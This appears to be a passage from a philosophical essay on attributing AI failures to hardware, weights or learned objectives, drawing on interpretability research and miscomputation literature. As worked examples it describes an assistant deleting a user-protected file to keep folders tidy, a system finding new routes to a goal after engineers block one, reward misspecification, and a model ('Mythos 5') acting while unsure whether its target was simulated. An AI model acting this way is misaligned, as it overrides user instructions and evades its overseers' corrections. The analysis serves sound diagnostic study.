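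A network may also spread the inner sum over several neurons. Suppose a is the inner sum and b is the third number, and two neurons hold 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b. Copying the first neuron from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3 changes the output to 14.4. Copying only the second changes it to 6.6, and copying both gives 15. To get 12, the researchers have to use a rotation to translate the two neurons back into a and b, replace only a, and translate the result into neuron values again. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, for example whether both pairs matched. The expected algorithm appeared only after such a rotation.

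### An algorithm that fits only some inputs

Real networks often match an algorithm only partly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned the 12-layer model GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. The model represented the numbers separately up to layer 4, and only their complete sum by layer 11. In between, "add the first two, then the third" fitted better than the other orders, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use the third number while it processes the second. But even this algorithm fitted only some of the time, and the researchers conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

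An account that adds all three numbers in a single step matched perfectly at every layer, but it could hardly fail because it includes no intermediate sums. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both how accurate an account with internal steps is and how many inputs it can cover. In a second task, with true-or-false expressions, two simple accounts each covered less than half of the inputs without any mismatch, while a combination of the two covered 88%.

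A high average match can also hide a complete mismatch on the inputs that cause failures. Suppose a network fails on 0.5% of inputs, and a patching test gives the wrong result whenever either of its two inputs is one of these. A random pair avoids them 99% of the time (0.995²), so an account can score 99% even if it is wrong about every failure. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes finding the groups of inputs on which an account fully holds, instead of giving one score for all inputs. An investigator can then check which group the failing inputs belong to.

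Patching also leaves some states of a network untested. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this kind of swap as a special case of intervention that uses only values that arise in the network. A flipped bit can create a value that no input would produce, so an algorithm that passes every patching test may still not help predict what the network will do on a faulty chip.

An imperfect match sometimes makes it possible to explain a failure. Suppose the adding network is correct except when the first two numbers are 7 and 8, so that 7, 8, 1 gives 15 instead of 16. One explanation is that it adds in the usual two steps but stores 14 as the inner sum. Patching can support this explanation. If the engineer copies in the inner sum from a run that starts with 9 and 6, and the output becomes 16, the second addition works and the first is at fault.

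A rival account, describing an algorithm in which 7 and 8 are supposed to give 14, fits the network perfectly but implies that nothing has gone wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case and suggest that the less accurate account may explain more, because it is simpler and lets us say that the network has misrepresented its input. That seems right for failures, since something always counts as a failure relative to a standard. The simpler account includes that standard, addition, and shows where the network departs from it.

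### Translations that fit anything

Causal abstraction reveals little about a network if researchers can use any translation between the network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the translation, a network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit. Roughly, if a layer still contains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated translation can work out what the algorithm would do and set the layer to a state that produces the required output.

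Sutter and colleagues then fitted translations to real language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. A flexible translation matched a simple algorithm perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. A simple linear translation came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. When the researchers fitted the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on others, the match broke down.

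Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network may implement many algorithms in this weak sense. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child judges pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether each pair matches, we expect the same method to work for pairs of arrows. A translation fitted to one set of names gives us no reason to expect that it will work for new ones.

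An engineer investigating a failure can therefore test the translation on inputs that weren't used to fit it, including new examples of the failure. The engineer can also apply the same method to an untrained copy of the network. If the match is equally good on the untrained copy, it comes from the translation rather than from anything the network learned. Allowing only linear translations also helps, but the engineer may then miss an algorithm that the network stores nonlinearly, as some small networks do.

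Engineers can test explanations based on aims in a similar way. An engineer might propose that the assistant deletes whatever it believes to be temporary, and look for the activations that represent the belief that a file is temporary. Patching those activations from a run with a temporary file into a run with notes.txt should then make the assistant delete notes.txt. Patching can change this belief because beliefs about a file vary from run to run, but it can't replace a learned objective because both runs use the same weights. To test the claim about the objective, the engineer has to compare models with different weights.

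### Choosing a level for a failure

The most useful level of explanation depends partly on who is asking. In Zednik's example of a system that assesses loan risks, an applicant wants to know which facts led to a refusal, while an engineer correcting the system needs to know how it combines those facts. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to know where in a self-driving car's hardware the last data are stored.

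The most useful level of explanation depends partly on the pattern of failures. Hardware explanations are most useful when failures occur on one machine but not on others running the same code and weights. Explanations based on learned objectives are most useful when failures that look different serve the same goal, especially if the system finds another route to it after engineers block the first.

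Many failures fall between these extremes. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A map of the most influential pixels would highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and predicts that other labels will cause similar ones. A description of CLIP's individual weights would be too detailed for that purpose, and saying that CLIP aims to read labels would add nothing to the explanation.

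### When explanations compete

Explanations at different levels often complement each other. "The assistant wants tidy folders" and "these neurons make the delete command more likely" can both be true, if the neurons are part of what gives the assistant that aim. A flipped bit could even cause a wrong aim. We could then cite the bit to explain how the aim arose and use the aim to predict which files are in danger.

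Two explanations compete when they predict different results for the same change. Suppose a model keeps deleting notes.txt, which the user asked it to protect. A tokenizer defect garbles the filename, so the model never learns which file the user means. Repairing the tokenizer should stop the deletions if the defect is the whole explanation, but not if the model is willing to sacrifice protected files for tidiness. If the repair works, the engineer should stop attributing these deletions to that willingness, although the model might still have it and act on it elsewhere.

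Explanations at the same level also often compete. One explanation is that Mythos 5 acted because it was sure its target was simulated, and another is that it was willing to act without being sure. Both are about beliefs and dispositions, and the replays with added signs of a real system counted against the first. Those replays would have been needed even if every weight were known, because someone would still have had to work out what the weights do when the evidence changes.

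## How far the comparison with a computer holds

An engineer who blames a model's weights for a failure and clears its chips is treating the model like an ordinary computer, where a program can have a bug although the machine is in perfect order. Written out as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. Software can be at fault while the hardware that runs it works correctly.
2. Weights stand to chips as software stands to hardware.
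3. Therefore, a model's weights can be at fault while its chips work correctly.

A swap test can establish this conclusion for a particular failure without comparing the model to a computer. But people also use the comparison to decide what kinds of fault a model can have, who is responsible for them, and whether an aim can be at fault separately from the weights. For those purposes, it matters exactly how a model resembles a computer.

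### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

The claim that software can be at fault by itself goes back at least to Turing (1950), who was answering the objection that machines never make mistakes. He distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine's output is false under the meaning people attach to it. A machine that works exactly as designed could still print "0 = 1". Turing thought the objection confused the two kinds of error, because only abstract machines, which are mathematical objects with no parts to break, never malfunction.

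Turing's other example, a machine that draws general conclusions from examples, is closer to a neural network. This method will sometimes produce false results even when it works as intended. Turing remarks that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. A child with a healthy brain can reach these conclusions from having seen too little of the world. Similarly, the chips were presumably adding and multiplying correctly when Gemma gave the wrong range for the randomNum function.

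Turing's wording fits answers better than actions. Deleting notes.txt is an action, not a false statement, so calling it an error requires a standard for actions, such as the user's instruction. Errors of functioning also depend on a standard, the machine's design, but people seldom disagree about what a chip is supposed to do.

### A taxonomy of miscomputation

When a computing system goes wrong, philosophers call it a miscomputation. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified miscomputations by the stage at which they arise, from the first statement of what people want to the running machine. They found that "malfunction", in its usual sense, covers only one of the types. The right-hand column below applies their types to the assistant that deletes notes.txt.

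| Type | What goes wrong in a program | Possible counterpart for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The requirements contradict each other, or people at different stages misunderstand one another | The developer wants folders to be tidy at all times, and also wants no deletions without permission |
| Failure | The design omits a requirement, or the algorithm does not meet it | The reward counts tidy folders and ignores protected files |
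| Slip | The code breaks the rules of its programming language | A typing error in the training program |
| Operational malfunction | The hardware breaks down | A memory fault flips a bit in a stored weight |

Only an operational malfunction requires faulty hardware, so the taxonomy supports the claim that software alone can be at fault. But the first three rows place the assistant's failure in the requirements, the reward or the training program. The table has no row for a network that runs its weights exactly but answers wrongly, because Fresco and Primiero were classifying conventional programs.

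*A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) extends the scheme to machine learning and treats the training data, the training program and the finished model as three parts of one system. Errors in the data or the training program count as design errors. For example, a developer might combine a loss that takes the logarithm of 1 − p, where p should be a probability, with a final layer that can output 5. When p is 5, the loss takes the logarithm of −4, which is not a real number, so the training program has no valid loss to minimise.

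The finished model can have two further kinds of error. It makes an error of prediction when its answer is wrong, and an error of justification when it gives the right answer for a bad reason, so it can be at fault even when all its answers are correct. In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow, because the training photographs often showed wolves in snow. The CoinRun agent made the same kind of error while the coin was still at the right-hand end.

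Conversely, a wrong answer doesn't always mean the weights are at fault. Part of what a model has to predict may depend on things absent from its input. Statisticians write this as Y = F(X) + ε, where X is the input, Y is what the model has to predict, and ε is the part of Y that no function of X can capture. Suppose an assistant must decide from the name alone whether to delete draft.txt, and users still need that file in 3 projects out of 100. Always deleting it is wrong in 3% of projects, always keeping it is wrong in 97%, and choosing at random falls somewhere in between, so no weights could do better than 3% without more information. If that is too many lost files, the developer should let the assistant open the file or ask the user.

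Buda and colleagues also cite a theorem that all classification methods do equally well on new inputs, on average across every possible dataset. The theorem is weaker evidence that errors are inevitable in practice, because the average includes vast numbers of datasets with no pattern to learn.

### Can software malfunction?

Some of the same philosophers have argued that a copy of a program cannot malfunction at all. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, first distinguish two ways ordinary objects go wrong. An object dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if others of the same model miss just as often. An object misfunctions if it does its job but also causes avoidable harm, as when a camera takes good pictures but overheats.

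All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so one copy can do the job worse than another only if the hardware interferes. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues conclude that each copy works correctly as an adding program and that the error is the programmer's. If a faulty compiler garbles correct code, as happened to Claude in 2025, they blame the compiler, which is also a program whose copies are all alike.

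They do accept that a whole type of software can misfunction, but only compared with another type. For example, if one word processor restarts whenever the user combines a left-to-right language with a right-to-left one, and another does the same job without restarting, the first misfunctions as a type.

If every copy of the assistant deletes notes.txt at the same rate, no copy is dysfunctional. But the model as a type misfunctions if a comparable model, such as last month's checkpoint, tidies folders equally well and keeps the file. A flipped bit makes one copy worse than the rest, which looks like dysfunction by the definition above. Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar case, a scratched CD-ROM that corrupts a single instruction, and lean towards blaming the hardware. That is reasonable, since reloading a clean copy repairs the damage without any redesign.

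The argument that software cannot malfunction still allows that a program's design can be wrong while the hardware works, which is all the comparison needs. Its claim that designers are to blame for every failure that hardware doesn't cause is more doubtful. De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue in *Can't software malfunction?* that this claim assumes software is self-contained and determines the behaviour of the machines that run it. They reject both assumptions for modern systems and think that the question of what failed often has no single answer.

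The two sides disagree about an accident in 2008. An update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file Windows needed to start. The update deleted the Windows file, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Floridi and colleagues attribute this to the design of the update. According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes end up also blaming the Windows engineers, for not making Windows refuse the dangerous request to delete the file. Buda and colleagues object that this only passes the blame to other software engineers.

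Their objection is fair about blame, but de Haas and Houkes are right about the causes. Either a better-designed update or a more cautious operating system would have prevented the accident. The same was true of the deletions by GPT-5.6. Weights are even less self-contained than most programs, since they depend on serving software and a harness.

### Hardware problems and programming errors

Dewhurst goes further than Floridi and colleagues. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2014) argued that a programmer's error cannot make a physically sound computer miscompute. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) adds that broken hardware doesn't miscompute either. On this view, hardware problems and design errors, including programming errors, do occur, but neither is a special kind of computational failure.

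Suppose a logic gate receives two inputs, each 0 or 1 volt, and switches on when their sum exceeds 1.5 volts. It computes AND, because it switches on only if both inputs are 1. If wear lowers the threshold to 0.5 volts, the gate switches on when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Dewhurst agrees that the worn gate is a malfunctioning component. But on this view, computing means following whatever rule the physical structure embodies, and the worn gate follows its new rule perfectly.

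An obvious reply is that the gate was supposed to compute AND. Another philosopher, Tucker, defines miscomputation as a mismatch between what a mechanism is supposed to do and what it does. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but would use the word "computation" only for what the mechanism actually does. The dispute is partly about words, but Dewhurst also has a stronger, practical reason to avoid the term "miscomputation". Using it for both a worn component and a programming error can hide that they need different diagnoses and repairs.

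Artificial neurons can go wrong in the same way as the gate. A neuron that multiplies each of its two inputs by 1, adds them, and fires when the sum exceeds a learned threshold of 1.5 also computes AND. If training sets the threshold to 0.5 instead, the neuron computes OR on every working chip.

| Inputs | Intended output (AND) | Worn gate | Neuron with a learned threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
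| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer cannot tell the worn gate from the badly trained neuron by looking at the outputs alone. The engineer can tell them apart by copying the network to another chip, because the copy includes the number 0.5 but not the worn gate.

Dewhurst would have to class the neuron's threshold as a design error, since no hardware is broken. This classification is acceptable if "design" includes training, but no programmer chose the threshold of 0.5. Whether the lack of a programmer's choice matters depends on how closely weights resemble software.

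### Are weights like software?

Swap tests rely on the strongest part of the comparison, which is that engineers can copy weights, move them between chips, and restore them from a clean file after a memory fault. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) describes this as the benefit digital computers offer in return for their high energy use and precise manufacture. He calls a digital model immortal because the same model can run on physically different machines and so outlive any of them. Developers also train many copies at once on different machines. Hinton points out in *Can the brain do weight-sharing?* that these copies can process very large datasets in parallel because they share their weights. Rounding can make two healthy chips give slightly different results, but this also happens with ordinary programs that do similar arithmetic.

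Unlike most software, a network's weights have no written specification for their individual parts. In philosophy of computing, a specification is a description with authority over the thing it describes, so if the two disagree, engineers should change the thing. For example, a program for computing factorials might return 1 for an input of 0, and otherwise multiply the input n by its own result for n − 1. For 4 it gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 24. If the programmer mistypes the multiplication sign as a plus sign, it gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 11. The fault is that one character, because the design requires multiplication there. If a network trained on the same task answers 11, nobody can point to a weight that is 0.2 and should have been 0.3.

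Buda and colleagues therefore say that a learned model has no functional specification level, because its function emerges from training. This seems right about individual weights but too strong about the whole model. A developer can publish rules for a model's behaviour and keep retraining it until it follows them, which gives the rules the authority of a specification. We can use these rules to establish that the model is at fault, but not to identify which part of it is.

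No one sets each of a model's weights by hand. Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas in ordinary computing the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. When Floridi and colleagues trace a fault to a designer, they assume that someone made the decision that turned out to be wrong. With a model, that decision may have been the choice of reward, as in the goblin case. But Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 and found no single cause of its biased reasoning. A defective chip can also damage weights during training without anyone making a decision.

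A third difference is that weights are data for a short program. The code that does the network's multiplications and additions stays the same whatever the weights are. On this view, the serving software is the real software and the weights are a very large table that it reads. Turing addressed a similar puzzle about how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely determine how it will react. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes others of a "less pretentious kind". He compared this with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change under it.

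Something can be both data and software. A Python script is data for the program that interprets it, and we still say that the script has a bug. Attribution also doesn't depend on whether the faulty part is data. If a tax program has correct code but last year's rates, the fault is in the table of rates, which the engineer should replace.

The objection does show that a comparison with only two places is too coarse, because the weights and the input are both data for the same program. A system prompt that stays unchanged for months can also work much like a stored program, although training doesn't set it.

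The comparison justifies blaming the weights rather than the chips, but it gives no reason to expect that a bug in the weights can be found the way a programmer finds one in code, particularly since a fact or habit may be spread over many neurons.

### Is the line between hardware and software real?

The argument could also fail if hardware and software were not really distinct. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several positions on whether they are. James Moor (1978) called the distinction one of the myths of computer science. Every program exists in some physical form, such as a pattern on a disk, and engineers built some early programs directly into the wiring. Moor thought the distinction was useful for dividing up work, but that one specialist could treat as hardware what another treats as software.

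Peter Suber (1988) argued that hardware is a kind of software, because he defined software as any pattern that something could read and execute. Every physical object has some pattern, and we can always invent a language in which that pattern is a program. This argument has the same weakness as the unlimited translations between networks and algorithms. If every object counts as a program in some invented language, calling an object software doesn't help us predict how it will behave or decide what to repair.

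William Duncan (2017) defends the distinction by judging machines and programs against different standards. A program contains the machine's instructions, so a machine that departs from them malfunctions. A program has a bug when it departs from its own specification. This works well for ordinary software, and it works for a model if we treat the weights and the serving software as instructions for the chips. A chip that multiplies two numbers wrongly is then at fault, even if the model's answer is good.

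Moor's point about practice seems correct, but it hardly affects failure attribution. Suppose a manufacturer etches a model's weights into a chip. For the owner, the weights are now hardware, because replacing them means buying a new chip. If one chip deletes notes.txt and others of the same design keep it, that chip is defective. If they all delete it, the fault is in their shared design, and a perfectly made replacement will have it too. This test works wherever we draw the line between hardware and software, provided the same design can go into more than one device.

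### Mortal computation

That proviso would fail for mortal computation, a kind of computing that Hinton has proposed. Computers that learn what to do do not need software that is separable from the hardware, so engineers could build them from analogue circuits that use very little power. The learning method would exploit each device's peculiarities without needing a good description of them. What a device learned would therefore depend on that device and be lost when it stopped working.

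Suppose a component on an analogue chip is meant to output the value of its setting, but small manufacturing differences make it output 1.2 times the setting on one chip and 0.7 times on another. Training on the first chip sets it to 0.5, so it outputs 0.6. The assistant keeps a file if the output is above 0.5 and deletes it otherwise, so it keeps the file. When an engineer copies the setting to the second chip, the output is 0.35 and the assistant deletes the file. Neither chip is broken, because the method allows for such differences, and 0.5 was the right setting for the first chip. The swap test fails here because copying the setting to another chip also changes its effect.

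An engineer could still attribute some failures to a cause. If the first chip's multiplier later fell from 1.2 to 0.9, the result would drop to 0.45 and the assistant would start deleting files. An engineer who had measured the component before and after could attribute the failure to wear. If the component hadn't changed and the assistant had always deleted files, training would be the more likely cause.

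A successful repair would tell us less about the cause. Retraining the worn chip might raise the setting to 0.6, which would give 0.54 and save the file, even though training had not caused the problem. Hinton notes that knowledge can pass to a younger machine, which might learn by imitating the older one's answers. But it would then copy the wrong answers too, whether wear or bad training had caused them.

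Today's large models run on digital chips, so mortal computation doesn't undermine the swap tests on them. It does show that engineers need energy and precise manufacturing to keep weights separate from chips. We can't assume that every system that learns, including the brain, has this separation.

### Software bugs and mental disorders

Philosophers of psychiatry have used the comparison to argue that a person can have a mental disorder without a brain disorder. In David Papineau's version, from 1994, two people use the same word processor, one on a PC and one on a Macintosh. Because of a bug, the program deletes any passage they try to double-space. The circuits in both computers work properly, so the fault is entirely in the software. If the mind is related to the brain as software is to hardware, a mind could go wrong in a healthy brain. Jerome Wakefield has argued similarly.

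The argument appeals to people who think everything mental is physical but don't want to reduce psychiatry to neurology. Papineau used it against the claim that mental disorders are unreal unless they are brain disorders, and Wakefield used it against the view that all mental disorders are brain disorders. Fagerberg also counts Anneli Jefferson among the argument's defenders in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs* (2022). Fagerberg reads Jefferson's version as implying that a mental dysfunction need not be a brain dysfunction if different brains can realise it in different ways.

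Fagerberg thinks the comparison fails. A part is dysfunctional only if it fails to perform one of its own functions. People who flap their arms don't fly, but their arms are not dysfunctional, because flying is not a function of arms. Likewise, double-spacing is a function of the word processor, not of the computer's circuits, so the circuits can be working properly when double-spacing fails. But evolution selected the brain for its mental effects, so every natural mental function is also a function of the brain, and when one fails, the brain is dysfunctional. Fagerberg adds that this holds even if different brains realise the failure differently.

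This is a strong objection if functions come from evolution, as Papineau and Wakefield assume. Papineau also allowed individual learning to create mental functions, but that doesn't obviously help, because learning changes the brain and would give it the same functions.

Some disorders may not be dysfunctions. Dewhurst draws on Justin Garson's example of a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder. The child's brain may have developed as it should for that home, and the trouble begins when the surroundings change. Dewhurst compares such cases to design errors in a computer, whereas diseases such as Alzheimer's are more like hardware problems.

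### Where a learned objective fits

Fagerberg's test is useful for models because it requires us to identify what each part is for. For example, an assistant might delete notes.txt even though its chips are working correctly and its developer wanted it to keep protected files.

| Part | Is keeping the file its job? | Is it at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, their job is to do the arithmetic correctly | No |
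| Weights | Yes, the developer trained them for it | Yes |
| Learned objective | Only in the sense that it is the weights' job | Only in the sense that the weights are |

The weights can be at fault when the chips are not, because the weights have a function that the chips don't have. The same reasoning doesn't show that a learned objective can be at fault independently of the weights, because the developer or the training process gave the objective any function it has by adjusting the weights. In this respect, the objective is related to the weights as Fagerberg thinks the mind is related to the brain, and not as a word processor is related to a computer.

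One could object that training rewarded tidy folders, so an assistant that deletes notes.txt is doing what training selected it to do. The CoinRun agent is a clearer example. It resembles Garson's child, whose behaviour suited the home that shaped it. If training history determines what a model is for, neither the agent's aim nor its weights malfunctioned. Both did if the developer's intention determines it, so neither standard lets us fault only the aim or only the weights.

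Some conventional programs store their aim separately from the code that carries it out. A route planner, for example, may have a setting for whether to find the shortest route or the fastest. Suppose one road is 10 kilometres long and takes 20 minutes, and another is 14 kilometres long and takes 15 minutes. A planner set to "shortest" chooses the first road, and changing the setting to "fastest" makes it choose the second without any change to the search code. If a driver in a hurry gets the slower road, an engineer can test the setting and the search code separately to find which is at fault.

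A trained network has no such setting unless training happens to produce one. To establish that it did, researchers would have to show that changing the setting alters what the model pursues but leaves its skills intact. The aim would then have a separate location within the weights, so an engineer who wanted to replace it permanently would still be editing weights.
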